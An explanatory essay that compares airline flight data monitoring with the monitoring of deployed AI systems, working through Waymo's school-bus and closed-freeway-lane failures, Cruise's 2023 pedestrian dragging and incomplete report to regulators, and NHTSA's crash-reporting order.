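# Where the flight data monitoring analogy breaks down for deployed AI systems

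## How flight data monitoring works and what it relies on

Flight data monitoring (FDM) is the routine recording and analysis of data from ordinary flights, which airlines use to find unsafe trends and correct them before they cause an accident. In the United States it is called flight operational quality assurance (FOQA). The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for civil aviation, requires an FDM programme from every airline that flies aeroplanes heavier than 27,000 kg on international commercial routes. Its standard, which the aviation safety site SKYbrary reproduces in *Flight Data Monitoring (FDM)*, also requires the programme to be non-punitive.

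Flight data monitoring appeals as a model for AI because an AI system in daily use also leaves a stream of records, and its faults may also show up as small deviations long before anyone gets hurt. Whether the method would work for AI depends on features of aviation that airlines rarely have to think about.

### From recorder to remedy

An airliner usually carries two flight data recorders. The crash-protected "black box" is for accident investigators and typically overwrites its data after 25 or 50 flying hours. Flight data monitoring mostly relies on the quick access recorder, which takes its data from the same aircraft systems and often stores more of it. Some quick access recorders can record over 2,000 parameters (measurable variables such as airspeed or flap position), according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004). Most parameters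 are recorded once per second.

*Flight Data Monitoring* (2013), a manual for airlines from the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), describes what happens to the data next. Staff collect a memory card every day or every few days, or the aircraft transmits the file wirelessly once it has parked and shut down its engines. Software on the ground converts the raw binary into units such as knots and feet, checks the quality of the recording and searches it for events.

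The analysis comes after the flight, sometimes well after, so FDM protects later flights rather than the one that produced the data. Airlines typically compile the results monthly or more often. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set a target for how quickly the software should process the data, which applies from 1 January 2028 under *ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025). For at least 80% of the flights whose data an airline collects, the software should process the file within 22 days, or before the aircraft has flown ten more times, according to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025).

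An analyst then has to decide whether each event really happened. The CAA warns that an accelerometer can stick and read 1.3 g in a stationary aircraft, where the true figure is 1.0 g. Every landing would then look harder than it was. An event can also be false when the data are correct. In an FAA example, an aircraft lines up with one runway and then sidesteps to land on the parallel one. The software reports a large deviation from the first runway's radio beam, even though the pilots flew where they intended. The analyst needs to know the aircraft and the routes, and is normally a current or recently retired pilot.

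If the event is real but the reason for it is unclear, someone needs to ask the crew, whose names the airline has already hidden. The gatekeeper does this, as the only trusted person allowed to link an event to its pilots. In the US, the gatekeeper is typically a working captain chosen by the pilots' association, and the airline cannot approach a pilot about an event without the gatekeeper's agreement.

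The conversation may lead to retraining, a rewritten procedure, or a request to an airport or air traffic control. One airline in the CAA's manual reviewed its go-arounds (landings that the crew breaks off to climb away again) and found one in which the crew raised the landing gear more than 30 seconds after moving the flaps. The airline added go-arounds to its next round of simulator checks, where crews saw how easily they forgot the gear if the pilot who was not flying missed the "positive climb" callout. After a change like this, the airline keeps monitoring the original measure and related ones, because a fix can move a risk somewhere else.

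### Exceedances and all-flights measurement

*GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, the CAA's guidance on the UK rule, defines the two main techniques the software uses. The older one, exceedance detection, searches for departures from the flight manual, the airline's standard operating procedures or good airmanship. An exceedance is a recorded value, or a combination of values, that crosses a predefined limit.

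The CAA's *GM2 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* gives examples of events to monitor, such as a rejected take-off at high speed, excessive bank below 100 ft, a loss of height just after take-off, and a stick shake (the warning that the wing is close to stalling). Each airline sets the values for its own aircraft.

Most triggers combine a phase of flight, an aircraft configuration and a value. "Speed brake on approach below 800 ft" requires the aircraft to be approaching, below 800 ft and with its speed brake (panels on the wing that add drag) out. Any one of these conditions is harmless alone. Programmers can add a location, so that an airport with a steeper approach for noise reasons does not produce too many alerts. They can also add a confirmation time, so that a one-second spike in the data does not count. The European Operators Flight Data Monitoring forum (EOFDM), a voluntary industry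 group, recommends this in *Flight Data Monitoring Analysis Techniques and Principles* (2021).

The second technique, all-flights measurement, drops the limit altogether. The airline keeps selected measurements from every flight, including the uneventful ones, to establish what is normal. These might be the take-off weight, the speed at lift-off and how fast the nose came up. Plot that last figure against weight and airport, and a shift in the pattern may point to an inaccurate training simulator, a problem at one airfield or a new intake of pilots, with no single flight having done anything wrong. (Analysts can also let software group similar flights and look for odd clusters, with no preset limits at all.)

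### A late-flap approach, worked through

A hypothetical airline requires landing flap, the wing setting that lets an aircraft fly slowly enough to land, to be in position by the time the aircraft descends to 500 ft above the airport. On the last part of the approach, its pilots may fly at most 15 knots above a reference speed.

One of its aircraft descends through 500 ft at 700 ft per minute, 20 knots above the reference speed, with the flap still moving. The flap reaches the landing position at 430 ft. The speed falls within the limit at 300 ft, and the landing is unremarkable.

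The descent from 500 to 430 ft above aerodrome level (AAL) takes six seconds, which at one reading per second gives about six readings with the flap out of place. If the airline's confirmation time is three seconds, that is enough to trigger the event the CAA lists as "late land flap (not in position below 500 ft AAL)". The excess speed lasts some 17 seconds, so it triggers "approach speed high below 500 ft AAL" too. The list also has "approach speed high within 90 seconds of touchdown". If the airline uses that event, it will be triggered as well, because at this rate of descent 500 ft is only about 43 seconds from the runway. One slightly hurried approach has then produced three events, which is a good reason to be careful about adding totals across event types.

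Each event then gets a severity grade. For a procedure that requires landing configuration by 1,000 ft, the CAA manual suggests trigger heights of 1,000, 800 and 600 ft. The invented airline follows the same pattern, using 500, 400 and 300 ft. Its crew had not set the flaps for landing by 500 ft but had done so by 400 ft, so the flap event is graded low. The speed event is also graded low, because the aircraft was 5 knots over the limit and the medium grade starts at 10 knots over.

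This kind of grade measures deviation, and EOFDM insists that nobody should read it as a measure of risk. The software assigns it from flight data alone, so an analyst has to supply the context needed to judge risk. For example, an aircraft that crosses the start of the runway too fast might run off the end if the runway is short and wet, but the same excess speed poses no immediate danger if the runway is far longer than the aircraft needs.

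A single low-grade event will rarely lead to anything. What matters is how often it recurs, and for that the airline divides by the number of approaches:

| Period | Approaches | Late-flap events | Rate per 1,000 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4,000 | 12 | 3.0 |
| Second quarter | 5,000 | 15 | 3.0 |
| Third quarter | 5,200 | 26 | 5.0 |
| Third quarter, one runway | 700 | 14 | 20.0 |
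| Third quarter, all other runways | 4,500 | 12 | 2.7 |

More flying explains the rise from 12 events to 15, but it doesn't explain the rise to 26 as easily. At the old rate, 5,200 approaches would produce 15.6 events on average, and 26 or more by chance about one time in a hundred. This is weaker evidence of a real change than it seems, because an airline that tracks fifty kinds of event should expect a chance rise that large in one of them about every second quarter.

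Splitting the figures by runway shows that the increase comes from one runway. At the old rate, about two events would be expected there, but there were 14. If the events are independent, the probability of seeing that many at the old rate is less than one in ten million. Everywhere else, the rate has not risen and may have fallen.

A real airline missed a pattern of this sort. When UK accident investigators examined a Boeing 767's hard landing at Bristol, they found that the operator had an unusually high rate of hard landings on runway 09 compared with the airport's other runway. The operator already had the data but had analysed it by airport, and at that level Bristol did not stand out. It also had not set a rate of hard landings above which it would act.

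Measuring every flight might have given the invented airline an earlier warning. Suppose the typical height at which crews had landing flap in position for that runway fell from 900 ft to 700 ft during the second quarter. Hardly any crews would have crossed the 500 ft line yet. The gatekeeper then speaks to a few of the crews and hears that controllers there have begun asking arriving aircraft to keep their speed up until late. The recorder doesn't capture these requests. The airline raises the issue with air traffic control, warns its pilots, and monitors the runway's late-flap rate, go-arounds and long landings for the next few months.

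### What the recorder misses

The CAA acknowledges that the recorder does not store everything the crew sees on its displays, and that a recorded value can come from a different source than the one feeding the pilot's instrument. EOFDM gives the example of an aircraft that records its pitch angle from one navigation unit while the cockpit display uses three. Readings can also be too infrequent or too coarse. In some installations, the acceleration signal passes through a unit that filters out rapid changes, so the data lacks the peaks that mark a hard landing.

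Flight data also include little or nothing about other traffic, conversations with controllers, visibility, fatigue or structural damage. A laser pointed at the cockpit or a near-collision with a vehicle on the ground leaves no clear trace. According to the CAA, the data show what happened, but you have to find out why.

Airlines can tolerate this because pilots also file their own reports, and each source can reveal gaps in the other. When a pilot reports a hard landing that the software didn't detect, the analyst looks for a fault in the trigger or the sensor.

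### Six conditions

Flight data monitoring relies on six features of aviation. The guidance states some of them, mainly the ones about trust, and assumes the rest.

1. Limits can be written in advance. The flight manual fixes the aircraft's envelope, the range of states its designers intend it to operate in, and the airline's procedures narrow that further. Where neither gives a number, the spread of past flights can suggest one. It also helps that the list of disasters is short. EOFDM's detailed guidance for aeroplanes covers four: leaving the runway, losing control in flight, flying into terrain, and colliding in mid-air. An airline can therefore write a broad trigger such as "too fast for the runway that remains", which catches most routes to an overrun, including ones that nobody foresaw.

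2. Flights are alike enough to compare. A rate per 1,000 approaches means something because an approach at one airport is much the same kind of thing as an approach at another. The likeness has limits. The same trigger can give different results on two aircraft of one model with different engines, and Bristol's two runways turned out not to belong in one average. But an analyst can name the differences that matter (runway, weight, weather, aircraft type) and sort by them.

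3. The record captures the harm or a close physical precursor. Suppose the manufacturer's limit for a landing is 2.1 g. The recorder measures that acceleration directly, so an airline can set one trigger above 2.1 g to catch landings that may have bent something and another below it to see how close the rest are coming. Where the record holds no such quantity, as with the vehicle on the ground, FDM has nothing to work on.

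4. The recorder is independent of what it monitors. Pilots do not write the flight record. People tend to cover up mistakes, as the CAA's manual acknowledges, and a hard landing that the crew never reported is in the data anyway. A bad sensor can mislead the crew and the recorder alike, so the independence is not perfect, but a pilot cannot make a fast approach look slow by describing it well.

5. One operator holds the data and can act on it. The airline employs the pilots, writes the procedures and books the simulators. Under the CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, the safety manager passes each problem to the manager in charge of the process concerned, who should act within a reasonable time. An airline may hire another company to run the analysis, but the responsibility stays with the airline. Some remedies do lie with an airport or with air traffic control, and for those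 the airline at least has figures to show.

6. The data are protected enough for people to cooperate. Management and the pilots' representatives sign a written procedure that settles who may see what, and when a crew loses its confidentiality, which is for gross negligence or a significant continuing danger. US law also shields the data that airlines share with the regulator. None of this is a courtesy. The recorder cannot explain why a crew flew fast, and pilots who expect punishment have little reason to.

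The last two conditions are organisational, so a law or contract could in principle create them in another industry. The first three are much harder to create because they depend on the nature of flying, and a regulator cannot make another activity resemble it.

### From flights to logs

This kind of monitoring is hardest to apply to AI systems that run on general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks their developers did not specify. The same model may draft a letter to a landlord, debug a program and talk to someone who cannot sleep. The developer is the organisation that trains the model, and the deployer uses it in a product or service. The deployer may be the developer itself, a bank or hospital that rents access, or, if the developer publishes the trained parameters, anyone with suitable hardware.

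Instead of a flight recording, deployed AI systems have a log, the stored record of a system's inputs, outputs and actions. In some ways a log is richer than anything an airline has, since it can hold every word exchanged between a person and the system. But it contains no obvious counterpart to a check such as "landing flap by 500 ft", and the monitored system wrote much of the text. The log also stops when the user closes the window, so it doesn't record what the person does next.

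Many AI systems fit the analogy with aviation better than that. A driverless car has a speed and a position on a road, and a medical tool that does one job handles broadly similar cases. The analogy can therefore hold in part, and it is useful to ask which of the six conditions each system meets and whether anything else could serve the purpose of those it doesn't.

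## Waymo's driverless fleet and its telemetry

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is the closest thing in AI to an airline. It owns its cars, writes the software that drives them and can update the whole fleet remotely. The fleet had 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Driving is a physical task, the cars carry their sensors on every trip, and traffic law sets many of the limits that an airline would find in its manuals.

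The cars also have something like a flight envelope. An operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated vehicle's makers intend it to drive. Inside that domain, a car of Waymo's type handles all of the driving and should bring itself to a safe stop if something fails, as NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) explains. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the US accident investigator.)

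Waymo can shrink the domain at short notice. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars came to an impassable flood on a 40 mph road, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, which Waymo submitted to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). By the end of that day, according to NHTSA's reply, Waymo had tightened the weather limits and updated the maps on every affected car, although it had no permanent fix yet.

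### What the cars record and what Waymo publishes

Telemetry means the measurements a vehicle automatically sends to its operator. Waymo's cars measure their own speed, position and braking, and track what is around them with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Their records describe their surroundings in far more detail than an airliner's recorder, which holds little or nothing about other traffic.

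Several quantities could serve as exceedances. The simplest is hard braking. Another is time to collision, which is the gap to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind a cyclist and gaining 10 metres every second has a time to collision of two seconds. Rule violations could also be used, as could requests for remote help, in which the car sends a question to a human agent, who gives it information or advice. If many of those requests come from one junction, the software probably handles that junction badly.

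The triggers in this table are invented, to show what an event definition might look like:

| Measure | A possible trigger | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Deceleration above 4 m/s² | No rates on Waymo's safety hub |
| Time to collision | Less than 1.5 seconds | No rates on Waymo's safety hub |
| Rule violation | Passing a school bus while its stop arm is out | Waymo has said it analysed a rise in the rate of this event in 2025 |
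| Request for remote help | More than a set number per 1,000 miles | The wording of one request, from a federal investigation |

Waymo probably monitors braking and near misses, but this is an inference. The files it offers for download, described in its release notes (Waymo, 2025), contain only crash and distance data: miles by city, crashes with their federal report numbers, and comparisons with human drivers.

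The recall filings give more detail about Waymo's internal monitoring. They mention "field monitoring", an analysis of event rates, a Field Safety Committee that can restrict service or order an urgent software change, and a Safety Board that decides on recalls. Most of this resembles airline safety management.

### The comparison with human drivers

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The rates are 0.67 per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, or about 180 crashes instead of roughly 1,020. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95%, though this rests on only about three crashes, against an expected 58.

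*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, starts its estimate of the human crash rate with police-reported crashes and state mileage records for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places. Waymo then makes three choices that affect the result.

The human crash rate used for comparison counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. Waymo's rate counts only Waymo's cars, so the human rate has to count cars too. Otherwise, human drivers would look nearly twice as safe as they are.

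The human benchmark also accounts for injury crashes not reported to police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would fall to about 2.6 per million miles, but Waymo's advantage would still be about 74%.

The last adjustment is for location. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo weights the human rate by where in each city its own cars drive. It can't do the same for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

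Much of the dispute is about what the comparison leaves out. It excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles, and it pools all the software releases. It covers five areas, while Waymo operated in 15 cities by November, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, distracted or in old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo's study with the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses this. It compared insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles with those for recent car models and still found 90% fewer claims for bodily injury.

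The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, also found that Waymo crashes less often than human drivers, though the gap is smaller than in Waymo's own figures. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study used about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted crashes serious enough to report to the police. Austin was the only city where Waymo did worse than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a different kind of crash and run to mid-2026, so both results could be right. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*,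 remains sceptical, arguing that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

These objections limit where the 82% figure applies more than they cast doubt on its size. On city streets in the places Waymo has driven most, only a very large error could erase a gap that large.

### Deaths are too rare to wait for

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough to make one meaningful. If a fleet causes λ deaths per mile on average, its chance of driving n miles without any is e^(−λn). That chance falls to 5% when λn is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20), so n is about 3/λ.

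RAND, a US research organisation, published this calculation in 2016 using a national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. If a fleet drove that far with no deaths, its operator could claim with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than the average human driver.

Waymo has now driven almost exactly that distance, but the figure assumes no deaths. One death, regardless of fault, raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. The death rate also covers every kind of American road, so it is only a rough guide to city streets.

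A bigger difficulty is that the software keeps changing. Suppose the fleet drives 4 million miles a week and a faulty release stays on the road for nine weeks. Average human drivers would cause about 0.4 deaths over those 36 million miles. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have about a two-in-three chance of causing no deaths in that time, so a record without deaths would provide almost no evidence about the release's safety.

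Injury crashes are more useful. At Waymo's usual rate there would be about 24 in the same nine weeks, and a doubling would be hard to miss. But cars can do something plainly dangerous long before anyone is injured, or without injuring anyone. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo had a faulty release on the road for about nine weeks, and nobody was hurt. A fleet therefore needs to track precursors, just as an airline tracks late flap extension instead of waiting for runway overruns.

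### School buses in Austin

The release was dated 20 August 2025 and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. It changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo had already added features to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus. The car then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

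Waymo's field monitoring detected the first event now attributed to the software fault on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. The company's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in the rate of such events, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Because the cause was in the software, the engineers had no pilot to interview and needed no gatekeeper.

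In Austin, Texas, the school district's police found the violations on video. Bus drivers had not reported them, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district reviewed its footage only after hearing of a similar case in Atlanta. It had the footage because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 (School Transportation News, 2026).

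Waymo's filing doesn't make clear whether the rising rate alone would have prompted the company's analysis. An Atlanta television station had already shown its video in September, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October in response to a media report, according to Michigan Public (2025).

Many airlines compile their monitoring results only once a month. Waymo, by comparison, decided on an urgent fix on 30 October and had installed it on every affected car by 17 November, eight weeks after the first event, but the violations continued.

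Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that by 20 November the district had counted 19 illegal passes, or about 1.5 a week, and had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the school run. Waymo declined. It believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of the 19 passes happened after Waymo first told the district about software changes, but the rollout was still under way, so those cars may not have had the fix.

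That excuse no longer held after the district recorded another violation on 1 December. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reports that the district said the changes had not resolved the issue. By mid-January the total had reached 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

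Nobody could have told in January, from Austin's numbers alone, whether the fix had worked. The 19th violation was on 14 November, so the district recorded five in the roughly eight weeks after the rollout. At the old rate there would have been about 12, or perhaps nine excluding school holidays. With nine expected, there would be about a one in nine chance of seeing five or fewer even if the fix had done nothing.

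Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that by November 2026 NHTSA had opened a new inquiry into whether the update had failed, and that most of the violations under review had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January a Waymo car stopped for an Austin school bus and sent a remote agent in Michigan a prompt asking whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB reconstructed the incident with the help of video.

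The case also exposes a weakness in automatic checks of the car's record. An aircraft's late-flap trigger uses a sensor that measures the flap directly, but a trigger for "passed a school bus with active signals" requires the software or a human agent to recognise something outside the car. The same recognition error that makes the car break the law may also make the automatic check miss the violation. Waymo can reduce this risk by having people or separate software review the video afterwards. In Austin, the cameras on the buses provided a second source, much as pilots' reports do for an airline.

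### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the spring of 2026, and again in the autumn after a recall meant to stop it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the spring events. Rivers gives the autumn counts, and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) gives the date of the software update.

| Dates in 2026 | Entries into closed lanes | What followed |
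|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, changed the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Waymo updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | California banned driverless Waymos from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo paused freeway trips nationwide |

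On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The incidents drew the attention of the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It filed a new recall on 19 November, before it had finished a remedy.

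The failure was mostly in Waymo's response. Waymo went back to freeways with a remedy that did not hold, and when its cars began entering closed lanes again in October, it kept them on freeways for weeks. It began the nationwide pause only after the state had acted. The telemetry does not seem to have been the main problem, since the Field Safety Committee met the day after the latest events in both April and May. The list of events to monitor was not the main problem either, at least by the autumn, because "entered a closed lane" had been the subject of a recall in June.

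A failure at the earlier stages is harder to rule out completely. The filing records no committee meeting between the single entry on 11 April and the five entries on 19 April. Either nobody had noticed the first event, or one event was not enough to call a meeting.

It is also hard to prove that a fix for a rare fault has worked, and the calculation for deaths applies here too. If, for example, the cars wrongly entered one in every 200 closed lanes they encountered before the June update, Waymo would need about 600 encounters without an entry to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all, and about 6,000 to show a tenfold improvement. Simulation can supply some of these encounters. Neither the filing nor the safety hub gives the number of closures the cars encountered, so an outsider cannot tell how much evidence Waymo had when it returned to the freeways.

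### How far driving meets the first three conditions

Limits written in advance are easier to find in driving than in almost any other use of AI. The law specifies when to stop for a school bus, and cones mark a closed lane. In both sets of failures, though, the software gave too much priority to one rule over another: keeping out of a bus's way over staying stopped, and avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of roadworks. A list of limits can detect the resulting violations afterward, but it doesn't settle in advance which rule should take priority when two conflict.

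It is also unclear whether to judge a Waymo's driving against the law or against how people drive. On 12 January, a Waymo and five human drivers passed the same school bus in Austin. All six broke Texas law, but the Waymo was unremarkable compared with the drivers around it. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the 2025 recall. An airline would count every exceedance first and argue about its importance later, which seems the better order for cars too.

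Trips are alike enough to compare, but miles are often the wrong unit. For school buses, the natural rate is violations per 1,000 encounters with a stopped bus, which corresponds to late flap settings per 1,000 approaches in aviation. Austin's figure of 1.5 violations a week doesn't account for how many buses the cars stopped for correctly.

Shared software makes the cars easier to compare than pilots, because a difference between two streets is unlikely to come from a difference between drivers. It also makes faults occur in clusters. Seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area in one day, and if they all met the same closure, they are closer to one event than to seven. Treating them as independent, as the airline example treated late flaps, would overstate the evidence.

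Waymo's telemetry captures harm from collisions well. The sensors let Waymo estimate how much a crash changed each vehicle's speed, and in 41% of its reported vehicle crashes the change was under 1 mph. The record also covers the moments before an impact. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and Waymo could say that the car had detected her as soon as she began to emerge (Education Week, 2026).

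Waymo's telemetry is less useful when the harm happens away from the car. In March a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) points out that incidents like this rarely appear in the federal crash data used for Waymo's safety figures. The car's log would show that the car stood still for two minutes with an ambulance nearby. To learn whether the delay hurt anyone, Waymo would need to hear from the ambulance service or the hospital.

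## Cruise and the rules on reporting automated vehicle crashes

Even when a car's record captures the harm, people outside the company still have to find out about it. In 2023, a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street with its cameras running. Cruise took a month to mention the dragging in a written report to NHTSA.

### The crash and what the car recorded

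On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, and she ended up underneath it. It stopped, then moved off and dragged her about 20 feet before stopping again. This account comes from NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which settled the regulator's case against Cruise in September 2024.

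Fortune (2024) reported that the car moved off because its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and begun a pullover manoeuvre to get out of traffic. The detection system did not register that anyone was under the car, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

Cruise had a 45-second, nine-pane video of the pullover and the dragging, and anyone who watched it could see the harm that the software missed. An automatic search for "pedestrian under vehicle" would probably have failed because the detection system did. A cruder trigger, such as "car moves again within a minute of any collision", might have worked better. It needs only a speed reading and a sign of impact, so it would have flagged this trip however the software classified what the car had hit.

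### What Cruise told the regulator

The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA by videoconference and left out the dragging. They tried to show the video, but technical problems kept the crucial part from playing. Cruise sent NHTSA a full copy later that day and then filed the written report that was due within one day. The form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Both that report and the ten-day report on 11 October ended at the car's first stop. The dragging first appeared in an update on 3 November.

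Some employees knew before the briefings that the robotaxi had dragged the woman, but they hadn't told the colleagues who were to speak to regulators. Those colleagues found out while watching the video with officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Meanwhile, Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with making sure journalists knew that another car had hit her first.

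These details come from an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired. Cruise reported that the firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents. The firm concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to deceive regulators in the briefings, although nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging aloud. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients include Cruise and GM, and that its report contains almost nothing about Cruise's dealings with GM. The investigation was therefore less independent than it might sound, though its findings were unflattering to Cruise.

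The criminal case was about the written report. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. This admission is compatible with the law firm's conclusion, which covers only what Cruise's staff did in the meetings. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and accept three years of conditions, and in return prosecutors deferred the charge. It had already agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty in NHTSA's case. The commercial damage came sooner. California took away Cruise's licence for driverless rides, and the company suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, according to Fortune (2024).

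NHTSA had the video on the first day because it had asked for it, and it discovered the omissions by watching the footage, according to an agency statement that SFist (2024) quotes. But NHTSA expects about 9,600 crash reports and updates a year, or 26 a day, and it uses them to decide which crashes to follow up. If a company's account ends too early, the regulator may see no reason to ask for the video. NHTSA depended on Cruise to pass on the car's recording of the harm.

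### The federal reporting order

NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01, issued in June 2021, required Cruise to file its reports. The order currently names 106 companies that make or operate automated vehicles or their equipment. It covers automated driving systems, such as Waymo's, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays attentive.

A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash had certain results. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed those results and the deadlines from 16 June 2025:

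| Type of crash | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies, goes to hospital or is hit while outside a car | One day, then an update at ten days | Five days |
| An airbag deploys | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Five days | Five days, for automated driving only |
| Any other crash of an automated vehicle | Monthly | Monthly, but not if damage is $1,000 or less and another vehicle ran into it |

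Companies also no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report, and usually only one company has to report each crash. The penalty for a late, incomplete or untruthful report can reach $27,874 a day.

NHTSA defends the longer deadline in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. It argues that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, that the agency often took several days to follow up, and that most companies contact it directly after a serious crash. The last argument is weak after the Cruise crash, because Cruise did contact NHTSA the next morning but left out the dragging. The one-day deadline does not explain the omission, though, since Cruise also left the dragging out of its ten-day report.

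The order runs until April 2028, but NHTSA also needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect the information. Nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks this approval. The last approval dated from March 2023 and lasted three years. In May 2026 NHTSA asked the office to reinstate it for three more years. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

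Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written narrative. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. NHTSA still sees the full text, so redaction would not have hidden the dragging from the regulator. But redaction makes it harder for anyone else to notice that an account is incomplete.

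### Why the counts are not rates

NHTSA expects 5,425 crash reports a year for automated driving and 3,704 for Level 2 assistance, plus 445 updates. These are planning estimates, and the actual reports are in the agency's public data files. The totals don't measure how often either kind of vehicle crashes, because they don't account for the number of vehicles on the road. Millions of cars have Level 2 systems, while there are only thousands of robotaxis.

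The order doesn't require companies to report their mileage or the number of vehicles they have on the road. Waymo's crash rates can be calculated only because Waymo chooses to publish its mileage. Commenters asked NHTSA to add mileage to the order in 2026, but it declined. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early warning of possible defects and says that it is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

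Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they hear about. A robotaxi company usually knows about a crash within minutes, but the maker of a privately owned car may depend on the owner to report it. The duty to report begins when a company receives "notice" of a crash from any source, including a news story or an unverified complaint. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with good telemetry may report more crashes than one without it simply because it detects more of them.

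In 2024, two Ford cars were in fatal crashes while using BlueCruise, the company's Level 2 system. Ford had been collecting data from the car in the San Antonio crash through two separate programmes. The NTSB found that one set of data ended about five and a half minutes before the impact and the other six seconds before it. Neither programme was built to transmit signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from social media, and of the other crash, in Philadelphia, a month later from federal investigators.

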